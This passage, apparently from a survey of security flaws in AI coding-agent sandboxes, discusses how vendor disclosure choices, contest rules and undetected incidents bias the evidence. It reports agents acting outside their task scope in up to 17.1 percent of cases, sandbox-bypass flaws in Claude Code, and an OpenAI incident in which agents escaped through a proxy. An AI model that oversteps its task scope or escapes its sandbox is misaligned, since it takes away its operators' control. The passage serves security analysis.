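An agent can cause harm even without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents given realistic prompts took well-meant actions outside the scope of their task in up to 17.1 percent of cases. None of the access-control papers in the survey deals with this.

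### How vendors shape the sample

The sample of twenty flaws and a handful of incidents is small and mostly limited to what vendors chose to disclose. According to the researcher's account carried by CIRCL, the empty-list flaw received a CVE only for sandbox-runtime. Claude Code contained the same flaw, and Anthropic fixed it without publishing an advisory or notifying users.

ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes another flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, present since the feature's general release in October 2025. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before researchers reported it. The fix was public in the source code, but the flaw reportedly got no CVE and the release notes did not mention it. The table does not include this flaw, and any vendor may have others like it.

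The hacking contest Pwn2Own added coding agents as targets in 2026, and contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Rashidi, the rules excluded attacks that required an agent's unsafe or permission-free modes. Contest results will therefore tend to leave out policy errors in which a user turns the protections off.

Incidents also go unreported when nobody detects them. When Anthropic published its first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first review also missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in them in August.

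The advisories rarely report whether attackers used a flaw. GCVE lists only published demonstrations for the two vm2 escapes it describes, so the table counts flaws and provides little evidence about attacks.

The cause of the OpenAI escape is also known only in outline. Willison (2026) reports that the proxy's maker released an update listing eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. OpenAI didn't say in its own account what kind of mistake let the agents through. The classification as a host interface error therefore rests on the proxy's role in the sandbox. A memory error or a faulty permission check inside the proxy could support the other reading.
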